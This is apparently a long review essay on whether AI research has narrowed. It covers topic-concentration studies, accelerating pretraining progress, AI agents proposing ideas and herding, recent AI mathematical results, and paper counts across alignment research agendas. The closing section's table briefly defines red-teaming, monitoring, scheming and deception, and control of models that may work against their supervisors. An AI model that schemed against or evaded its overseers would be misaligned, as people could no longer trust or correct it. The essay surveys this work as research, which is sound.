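Neural networks were already popular in the early 1990s. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, and the largest in the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network. It gradually lost its lead. Most researchers moved to other methods, but a minority kept working on neural networks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. It left the right label out of its top five guesses for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

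Neural networks may have taken so long to succeed because they lacked suitable hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors suited programs that followed rules step by step, while neural networks need a huge number of multiplications at once. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at this. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processors and four graphics chips. If she is right, the failures of the 1990s were poor evidence against neural networks, and some approach that runs badly on today's chips may be in the same position now, though her argument doesn't identify which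 one.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), put more weight on benchmarks, standard tests that score each method. In their account, US government funders introduced them from the late 1980s, after disappointing results in AI. Scores made it easy to see who was ahead and let newcomers contribute quickly, but they also discouraged work that would not raise a score soon. Koch and Peterson think this helped to produce a monoculture, but they concede that its success challenges the belief that science needs open-ended exploration.

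AlexNet supports both halves of their argument. A shared test let a minority approach overturn the consensus in a single contest, much as CASP did for DeepMind. But before neural networks could win such a contest, researchers had to keep working on them for two decades with little support and without good scores.

### How much has the field narrowed?

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos reported in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that the variety of themes in AI preprints had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than university research but more influential. In Zhou, Pan and Ke's longer series, the Gini coefficient across 150 topics fell until about 2012 and then rose.

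The largest study, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, by Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues, covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, meaning words that were frequent in that abstract and rare in others, and counted how many papers shared each word. The Gini coefficient of these counts stayed flat for 27 years, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. If the average keyword appeared in ten papers, the average gap between two keywords would have grown from 5.2 papers to 6.6.

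The change is real but moderate, and wording is not quite the same as topic. By the end of the period many researchers were using chatbots to write abstracts, which could have made the wording more uniform, but this can't explain a rise that began in 2017. Lu and colleagues also date the narrowing five years later than Zhou, Pan and Ke do, perhaps because one study covers all of computer science and the other only AI.

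AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same eight years. But "AI" here includes fuzzy logic, QR codes and software that recognises banknotes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the Transformer's share grew.

Lu and colleagues also tracked 3.7 million authors, giving each a subfield (AI, systems or theory) for every year in which they published. Of 918,862 changes of subfield, 54% were moves into AI. Someone who moves into AI and later moves back adds one change in each direction, so the share would be 50% if every change were a move into or out of AI and AI gained nobody overall. The count implies at least 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it over 35 years.

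The paper describes the typical researcher who moves into AI as mid-career, because the probability of moving peaks at an age of 31.8. But its supplement defines age as years since an author's first paper, so someone who first published at 25 would be nearly 57 at that peak.

Peer review also seems to be under strain. Reviewers at computer science conferences rate their confidence in their judgement, and the average across 73,089 reviews fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that many newcomers have become reviewers and that conferences struggle to match papers with experts. However, every review from before 2021 comes from a single conference, so part of the fall may come from adding other conferences to the data.

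*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows more clearly what people moved towards, based on topics extracted from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences.

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,445 | 8,733 | 19,800 |
| Papers with "language model" in a keyword | under 340 | under 340 | 3,720 |
| Papers on diffusion models (used to generate images) | almost none | 128 | 2,101 |
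| Papers on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 138 | – | 1,202 |

Language models went from under 4% of papers to 19% in three years. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold, but the total grew eightfold, so their share barely changed. Older language topics did worse. Machine translation papers at ACL, the main conference on language, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, while several narrower tasks shrank. Some of this may be relabelling, since a paper that translates with an LLM could count under either heading.

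The field grew while it narrowed, and the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. So most of the rest of the field lost share without losing people, which is much milder crowding than if everybody had left the alternatives.

### Are the ideas running out?

Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that each breakthrough uses up the variety that the next one needs. To test it, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea and counted the active ideas in each year. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It becomes active when it is first stable, inactive after three years without being stable, and active again if it becomes stable again.

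The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and after the Transformer in 2017, and declined after each jump. Lu and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of active ideas in each cycle. The curve levels off at a ceiling, a concept borrowed from ecology, where it limits the size of a population. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling. Towards the end of each cycle, the number of active ideas fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. It already seems to be bending downward in the LLM period.

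The method makes it hard to tell me-too ideas from real ones. It counts a product name as an idea if ten papers mention it for two years running, and it may miss a new concept built from old words, such as "attention". Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, which partly answers the second problem.

The curve fitting is a bigger worry. The model has six adjustable numbers per cycle, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has about six yearly observations, so it could fit almost any path closely. It also assumes that each cycle ends in a decline and estimates only when and how steeply. The model is therefore weak evidence that the declines are getting worse. The last few points are the least reliable, because a noun counts as stable only if it is still in use the following year, and the data end with a December 2025 snapshot. Papers missing from that snapshot would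 make ideas seem to die. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period after 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

They found a similar cycle in structural biology, first with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen proteins, and then with AlphaFold. AlphaFold doesn't fit the theory of exhaustion very well. It produced few new terms but revived many that had nearly gone out of use, because biologists could return to proteins whose structures they had been unable to determine.

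The study's most important gap is that it does not measure progress. A field that agrees on its vocabulary will coin fewer nouns, and Kuhn would have expected such a field to solve problems faster.

### A simulation of who does the reviewing

Several large AI conferences now ask authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues argue that this could narrow the field further. In their simulation of 100 scientists, five submit about 20 papers per round and the rest about two. Each paper goes to three reviewers, who prefer work close to their own interests, and the top quarter get in.

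The five prolific scientists submit about 100 of 290 papers. If we ignore the matching of papers to reviewers by topic, they do 5% of the reviewing when everyone is equally likely to review, 31% under the moderate version of the rule, and 34% under the strong version. Their interests also start out close together, so accepted papers drift towards those interests.

This shows that the mechanism can work, and Lu and colleagues claim no more than that. But they chose numbers that nearly guarantee the result. A paper one unit away from a reviewer's taste loses 1.5 points, while differences in quality lower a typical paper's score by about 0.004 points, far less than the random noise in each score. If reviewers in the model could recognise good work outside their own area, the same rule would do less damage.

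### How fast the field is advancing

None of this measures progress, so we need to look at what the systems can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best score on this index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That is when companies introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

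A second measure, pretraining loss, leaves out reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average penalty for giving the correct next piece of text a low probability, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

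Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Capabilities kept improving during that time. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Someone who judged the field by pretraining alone in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that it was exhausted.

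The size of the break is uncertain, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces along the way, which can shift the loss, and the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a declining loss curve for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as well.

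### Did concentration cause the speed?

There is a good argument that it did. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" what comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, improving that process improves everything built on it, and people who work on different applications still help one another. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, for example, computer vision used to have its own topics, but methods from language research have spread through it since 2023.

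*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) shows how such gains combine. Patel and Han took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Training on the newest text reached the same performance as training on the oldest with 12 times less computation, and using the newest recipe instead of the oldest did so with 3.7 times less. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they gave a gain of roughly 44-fold in six years. One person could therefore clean up web pages while another adjusted the Transformer, without any coordination, and a third could use both results. Kuhn's electricians benefited from sharing a theory in the same way. The tests were easy and the models tiny, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest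 systems.

The timing of the speed-ups fits less well with crowding as their cause. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by about a factor of two. If the crowded field as a whole had driven this, the leading companies would probably have sped up together. The gap looks more like two companies adopting the same technique at different times, though Anthropic may have found it easier to adopt because the two were already doing similar work.

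### Or was it money and computing power?

The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break in OpenAI's loss was simply the company catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had been unable to use before. On this account, the steep fall should not last.

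Computing power clearly matters a great deal, but its effect is not easily separated from that of concentration. Patel and Han suggest that research on model design was valuable mainly because it stopped training runs from breaking down as they grew, which made larger amounts of computation usable. Thousands of people working on one design solved those problems, and the solutions gave investors something to spend money on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see OpenAI's chart with computation instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That would at least show how much of the improvement came from using more computation.

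Scale also makes it harder to give alternatives a fair trial. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many ideas help little or even hurt in small training runs and help substantially only in large ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A university group testing a rival to the Transformer might see only the small gain and abandon it. This is the critical-mass problem with computing power in place of people, and a more expensive form of Hooker's lottery.

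Where money goes also affects what speeds up. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. So some of the faster progress on other benchmarks may come from companies training models for the kind of work those benchmarks contain.

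### Could the cost come later?

Some prominent researchers think machine learning has narrowed. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the Transformer, said in October 2025 that he was cutting back his own work on it because all the money and talent in the field had narrowed the research. A month later Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-created AlexNet, told an interviewer that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, and that there were now more companies than ideas. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) states that "Homogeneity kills research." Yann LeCun, one of its co-authors, worked on neural networks through the years when they were unpopular.

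Goldfeder and colleagues grant that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but say progress is fastest when people explore more kinds of solution. They offer no measurements for this. Their technical case against LLMs is that errors accumulate as a text gets longer. If each piece of text has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, an answer of 5,000 pieces has less than a 1% chance of being entirely correct. But models began improving faster just when companies trained them to write much longer chains of reasoning. The calculation assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, and reasoning models correct some of theirs.

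Raschka disagrees that the dominant approach is running out of gains. He thinks pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring, while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. This is also a complaint about crowding, but within the paradigm. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly again in 2026, the gains came from pretraining, the less popular part of the method.

AlexNet is a clear case for the pessimists, because it came from a minority that most of the field had written off. The Transformer and the LLMs that followed it support the optimists, because they came from the approach that was already winning, and the LLMs arrived after the field had begun to narrow. If the next breakthrough resembles the Transformer and LLMs, the narrowing will have done little harm. If it resembles AlexNet, it will depend on people who are now working on something else. It would then arrive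 years later than it could have, and current benchmarks would not show the delay.

Few researchers work on alternatives to the dominant approach. State space models, a rival design that handles long texts with less computation than the Transformer, appeared as a topic in 42 of the 19,800 conference papers from 2025. World models, which Goldfeder and colleagues favour, learn to predict how an environment will change. They appeared in 40 papers. The single label "large language models" appeared in about 1,300.

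It is also hard to pick which minority to support. Khanbayov and Kurban designed a test to identify topics about to take off, looking for ones that were new, fast-growing, moderate in size and spread across conferences. The test flagged 71 of 223 topics in 2022, and 19 of those at least tripled by 2025, twice the rate expected by chance. It missed 11 others that also tripled, including interpretability. The test also predicts only whether a topic will become popular, not whether its ideas are right.

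The field is large enough to back several candidates at once without taking many papers from language models. One per cent of the 2025 conference papers would be 198, more than four times the number on state space models, and moving that many away from language models would cut the total there by about 5%. Kitcher's model implies that any large community whose methods have diminishing returns should spread its effort in the same way. This approach could fail for lack of computing power, since the researchers behind 198 papers can't test a design whose advantage appears only in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

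## AI tools and AI agents: do they narrow research?

Scientists outside machine learning now use AI systems. This could narrow research if AI draws people towards the questions it handles best. It could also broaden research by making it less time-consuming to study questions that nobody had time for.

### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) examines 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods themselves.

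The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They started with examples from eight AI journals and conferences. The trained model then picked out other journals and conferences that published mostly AI papers, and these supplied better examples for a second round of training. Experts labelled a sample of papers by hand and nearly always agreed with one another. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged nothing else.

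Hao and colleagues flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. The most common techniques included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and the neural networks used to recognise images. Their study is therefore mainly about older tools for analysing data, and they call their analysis of chatbots and other recent systems preliminary.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI took 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

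These gaps probably exaggerate how much AI helps a scientist's career. Hao and colleagues count junior scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used it, so people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If AI made no difference and every paper had a 0.75% chance of using it, someone with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and someone with three papers a 2% chance. Users would have more papers on average even though AI had not helped them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which partly answers this objection. But people with similar early records can still differ in ambition, money or access to data, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

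### Measuring the range of topics

Hao and colleagues mapped every paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, and measured the distance from each group's average position to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 draws, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

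A single distant paper can determine a group's score on this measure. If 999 papers lie within one unit of the centre and the last lies ten units away, the group scores about ten, the same as a group spread evenly out to ten units. But AI papers also scored lower on entropy, which takes every paper into account, so a few outliers can't explain the result.

The comparison is a bigger problem. The abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but the calculation compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't estimate what science would have covered without AI. Papers that share almost any technique, such as MRI scanning, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. If 10,000 papers already cover a field and 100 AI papers on popular topics join them, the field still covers everything it did before. AI narrows the field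 only if the people who wrote those 100 papers would otherwise have worked on less popular topics.

AI may well narrow research, because its users seem to have favoured areas with plenty of data rather than areas that were especially topical, highly cited or well funded. This streetlight effect could leave out questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, meaning how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. For example, ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs, and one paper might cite the other in nine of them. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which in this example would mean seven pairs instead of nine. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which people gather around a popular paper without building on each other's work, and may duplicate it.

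Their own data suggest a less worrying explanation. Papers that cited an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of subjects than those that cited other work. A geologist and a cardiologist who use the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other, and neither do most users of Bradford's protein test.

### Has the arrival of chatbots changed the trend?

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* tracks topic diversity in whole fields, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It measures diversity as the average distance between randomly chosen pairs of papers, based on the words or scientific terms in each. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it began falling well before ChatGPT, and the decline has slowed slightly since 2021.

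Diversity in health and life sciences dropped faster after 2022, which fits the pessimistic view, but much of the drop came from stock phrases in licences, ethics statements and author contribution lists, which journals increasingly require. Removing 105 such phrases brought both fields much closer to a steady trend. In health sciences, a statistical test still favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about 7 to 1, but that evidence disappeared when the analysis left out 2025. The remaining decline may come from stock phrases that the filter missed or may be the start of a real change, and three years of data are too few to tell which.

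A flat line on this measure is only weak evidence that a field hasn't narrowed, because two random papers are rarely on the same topic. Suppose papers on the same topic are 0.90 apart and all others are 0.98 apart. If one topic grows from 5% of a field to 20%, the share of pairs in which both papers are on that topic rises from 0.25% to 4%, but the average distance falls by only 0.003. The fitted trend for physics implies a fall of about 0.002 over the decade, which counts as flat. By the same standard, the fall of 0.016 in computer science is large.

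Both studies can be right. If only a few percent of papers use AI, those papers can be narrower than the rest without noticeably narrowing the whole field. The narrowing would become visible if most scientists started using AI and the gap in breadth stayed the same.

### Ideas from AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, and some now read papers and propose new research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 proposals in 155 research areas across 12 fields, each made by giving an agent five related papers and asking for a new idea.

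They tried five language models and five ways of organising the work, from a single request to a tournament in which agents proposed, ranked and revised hypotheses. Most of the agents could search for more papers, but only ones available when the original five came out. The researchers asked for novelty in all the instructions, and in one they asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

| | AI ideas | Human papers |
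|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The first row measures breadth, which was 7.5% lower for AI and lower in every field except mathematics. Using several models closed about a third of the gap, since ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of ideas of the five models, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. The other four were fairly small open-weight models.

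Some of the gap may come from how Tang and Yang made the comparison. The same few models wrote all the AI ideas to fixed templates, which could make them look alike, as stock phrases did for medical papers. The human papers in the second row had to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, while the agents received all five. Published papers have also been through months or years of work. A fairer comparison would use the first ideas that scientists write down after reading the same five papers.

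Tang and Yang also checked what was new in each idea. About 90% proposed a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new question. That share is low, given that a question only had to be missing from five papers to count as new, but it would still amount to about 23,000 questions across the whole collection. Agents can produce so many ideas that even a narrow source might add to a field's variety, if the new questions differ from one another and somebody follows them up.

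### Agents that see one another's choices

Research agents will increasingly work alongside other agents, so they could herd as people do. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, tested this with 1,000 agents in ten communities of 100, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took turns choosing which articles to read in full, after seeing the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. In five communities, agents could also see how many earlier agents had picked each article.

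| | Earlier choices hidden | Earlier choices shown |
|---|---|---|
| Articles chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Articles chosen at least once across the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Gini coefficient of choices within a community | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Articles that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Agents' choices were already concentrated when they could not see what the others chose. Twenty-four of the articles received no picks from those 500 agents, presumably because the agents all had the same tastes. Showing agents earlier choices narrowed attention further, mostly around the same favourites.

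Chupilkin then tested whether popularity alone could attract readers. He took 20 articles of middling appeal and ran 20 new communities of ten agents. In each community, ten of these articles started with five fake selections, and all other articles started with none. Agents chose the articles with fake selections 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the same articles in communities where they started with none.

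These agents were copies of one model reading the same abstracts, so unlike people in an informational cascade, they had almost no private evidence to reveal, and the counts should have given them very little information. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the usual favourites also started at zero, which left the boosted articles as the only ones that seemed to have any support. Without human participants, the experiment also can't show whether agents herd more than economists do.

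Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game that penalizes herding. In each round, eleven agents simultaneously choose side A or side B. Those on the less popular side gain a point, and the others lose one. The agents know which side won the last three rounds. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest used a smaller model from the same family.

A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the smaller models, though that could be luck. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six they scored 0.33 points a round less than the smaller models. When all eleven were Pro agents, each lost 0.40 points a round, while eleven players tossing coins would each lose only about 0.25. The stronger model did worse than chance because its copies tended to reason alike. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage.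 This small pilot tested one pair of models with one to three runs per setting, so it shows that herding can happen but not how common it is.

Crowding hurts researchers less than it hurts players in this game. In the twenty-researcher example, people on the more popular approach share the prize but don't lose simply because others are there. The game still suggests that copies of one model may not divide themselves between research approaches if each decides alone. A laboratory with twenty agents could assign thirteen to one approach and seven to the other, which is much easier than reassigning scientists. It could not do the same for agents in other laboratories that use the same model.

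*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated research communities in which language models played scientists who chose topics, reviewed papers and competed for grants over ten years. Topics stayed most varied when most of the agents were "cautious explorers", who moved to new subjects close to their own. Communities made up mostly of explorers, who made bigger jumps, started out more varied but lost that variety as agents ran out of funds and left. In the larger simulations, 41% of explorers were still active in the tenth year, compared with about 53% of the other agents. The simulation shows how a funding system can lose its explorers, but it can't show whether a bold jump would lead to a discovery, because the agents could choose only from a fixed list of research directions and submitted existing papers as their own.

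### The evidence from mathematics

None of these studies measures discoveries, and there have recently been many in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's Claude models.

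Counts of solved problems can mislead when the problems are obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on an online list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier. Earlier solutions are unlikely to have gone unrecorded for the 100 most-discussed problems, because many people would have noticed them. Mathematicians had also worked on many of these 100 problems for decades, so they were not still open for lack of attention.

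In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems that it had given to a model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Only 21% were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by finding a case where it fails. By djbinder's count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI has therefore not only been disproving false conjectures.

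The model also applied ideas across distant subjects. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he calls "so different, they could not be farther apart". A model trained on work from many fields may be good at finding the distant connections that scientists tend to miss.

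This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only elaborate on its starting material, but it fits the finding that agents contribute methods much more often than questions. Mathematicians had already written down the questions, in some cases more than a century ago, and most other sciences have no comparable stock of precise problems whose answers a computer can check. A field can therefore make breakthroughs while its attention is narrow. It could solve its famous problems at record speed while posing fewer new ones, and a count of solutions would not reveal the shortage until few problems were left. At the recent pace, the other 68 problems would last about 13 months, though they are probably harder and mathematicians will add new ones.

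AI tools also change the choice between approaches, because each attempt takes little computing. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. A company can try all 4,000 problems on a list, whereas a person who spends five years on one conjecture gives up the others. Kitcher's question of how to divide a limited workforce then matters much less, though it still matters in biology, where somebody has to grow the crystals or run the trial.

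Progress elsewhere has been less even. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August, before the largest mathematical results, that people were reporting software vulnerabilities much faster than in 2025 and that mathematics had probably sped up. It found no clear change in seven measures of how efficiently computers perform particular tasks, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Easy checking can't fully explain this difference, because new versions of a chess program are also easy to test. The difference might come from how much money people have spent on each kind of problem, or from AI companies keeping their best improvements secret.

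Progress in mathematics may now be limited by how much people can read. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers once they have understood them. But the papers all arrived on one day, and ordinary submissions are growing too. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, according to METR's figures. If overloaded mathematicians fall back on papers they already know, as Chu and Evans would expect, or read only the solutions to famous problems, a useful technique in one of the other papers could go unread for years.

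## Counts of papers, people and funders in alignment research

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Most counts treat it as part of technical AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse. It is a small field within the very large field of AI research, so a neglected topic may have hardly anyone working on it. By the newest count, one per cent of the safety papers from 2025 is 13 papers, while one per cent of all the 2025 papers in Khanbayov and Kurban's data is 198.

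Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 2,182 safety papers, including 1,282 from 2025, among the 69,290 that ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. Another 2026 classification labels 2,328 of 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) as AI safety, covering 2019 to mid-2026. Both projects used a language model to classify each paper as safety or not, based on its title and abstract, and to assign it to one topic.

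### What the papers are about

The topics in the two projects are nearly the same. The last two rows of the table combine several small ones.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer | 457 | 398 |
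| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models on purpose to find out how they fail | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Add filters around a model to block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, weapons or hacking | 55 | 11 |
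| Monitoring | Watch a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what goes wrong when many AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims from people | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its supervisors | 9 | 2 |
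| Model organisms | Build models with a known flaw in order to study it | 5 | 3 |
| Policy, strategy, biological risk and AI welfare | Various | 39 | 29 |
| Harm evaluations and auditing | Test models for harmful behaviour, or inspect them from outside | – | 104 |

Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up 73% of the safety papers at the three conferences. In Silva's data, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training alone make up 72%. Adversarial robustness has a much smaller share there, probably because Silva counts work on fooling image-recognition models as reliability research, not safety.

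The 17 topics at the three conferences have an effective number of 6.1 (the inverse of the sum of their squared shares, 0.164), compared with 4.9 for Silva's 19 topics.

The mix of topics also changed as the field grew, according to Silva's figures. In 2020, interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers, and agent foundations 18%. By 2025 those shares had fallen to 33% and 0.6%, while research on attacking or constraining models had risen from 18% to 60%. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so agent foundations still grew from six papers to about eight. Its share fell because almost all newcomers worked on other topics.

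### How the categories change the answer

Red-teaming and adversarial robustness overlap a good deal, since both involve attacking a model. Merging them in the three-conference data lowers the effective number from 6.1 to 5.1, and adding safeguards to the same category lowers it to 4.2.

Splitting a category instead raises the effective number. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual list of papers and posts sorted by agenda, divides interpretability into 14 agendas, such as reverse-engineering the steps a network performs or breaking its internal signals into recognisable concepts. If the 657 conference papers on interpretability were spread over those 14 agendas in the same proportions as the review's list, the effective number would rise to 10.7.

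Apart from its separate lists for the AI companies, the *Shallow review* has 772 entries under 74 agendas. Even the largest agenda, a miscellaneous group of red-teaming work, has only 57 entries.

| Data | Categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three conferences, original topics | 17 | 6.1 |
| Three conferences, red-teaming and robustness merged | 16 | 5.1 |
| Three conferences, interpretability split into 14 | 30 | 10.7 |
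| Silva, topics | 19 | 4.9 |
| Silva, groups of topics | 7 | 4.1 |
| Arb Research, agendas | 74 | 42 |
| Arb Research, top-level sections | 7 | 4.5 |

The same list of 74 alignment research agendas can yield a count of about four topics or 42, depending on how finely it is divided. The fine divisions overstate the variety because many of the agendas share methods and assumptions, while the coarse ones understate it by grouping dissimilar work. For example, "black-box safety" includes both unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and studies of chatbots' personalities. The seven-way groupings give fairly similar counts, 4.1 and 4.5, although they come from different sources and divide the field differently.

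Errors in sorting papers affect the counts less than the choice of categories does. Silva had a second language model sort a sample of the papers, and it put 85% of them in the same broad group as the first model had.

### What counts as safety

Totals vary even more than measures of concentration. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for papers containing any of 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, 2,874 of which matched only safety keywords.

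Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's method classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes general robustness and uncertainty, while Silva chose the narrower definition in AI companies' safety policies, which centres on misuse and loss of control.

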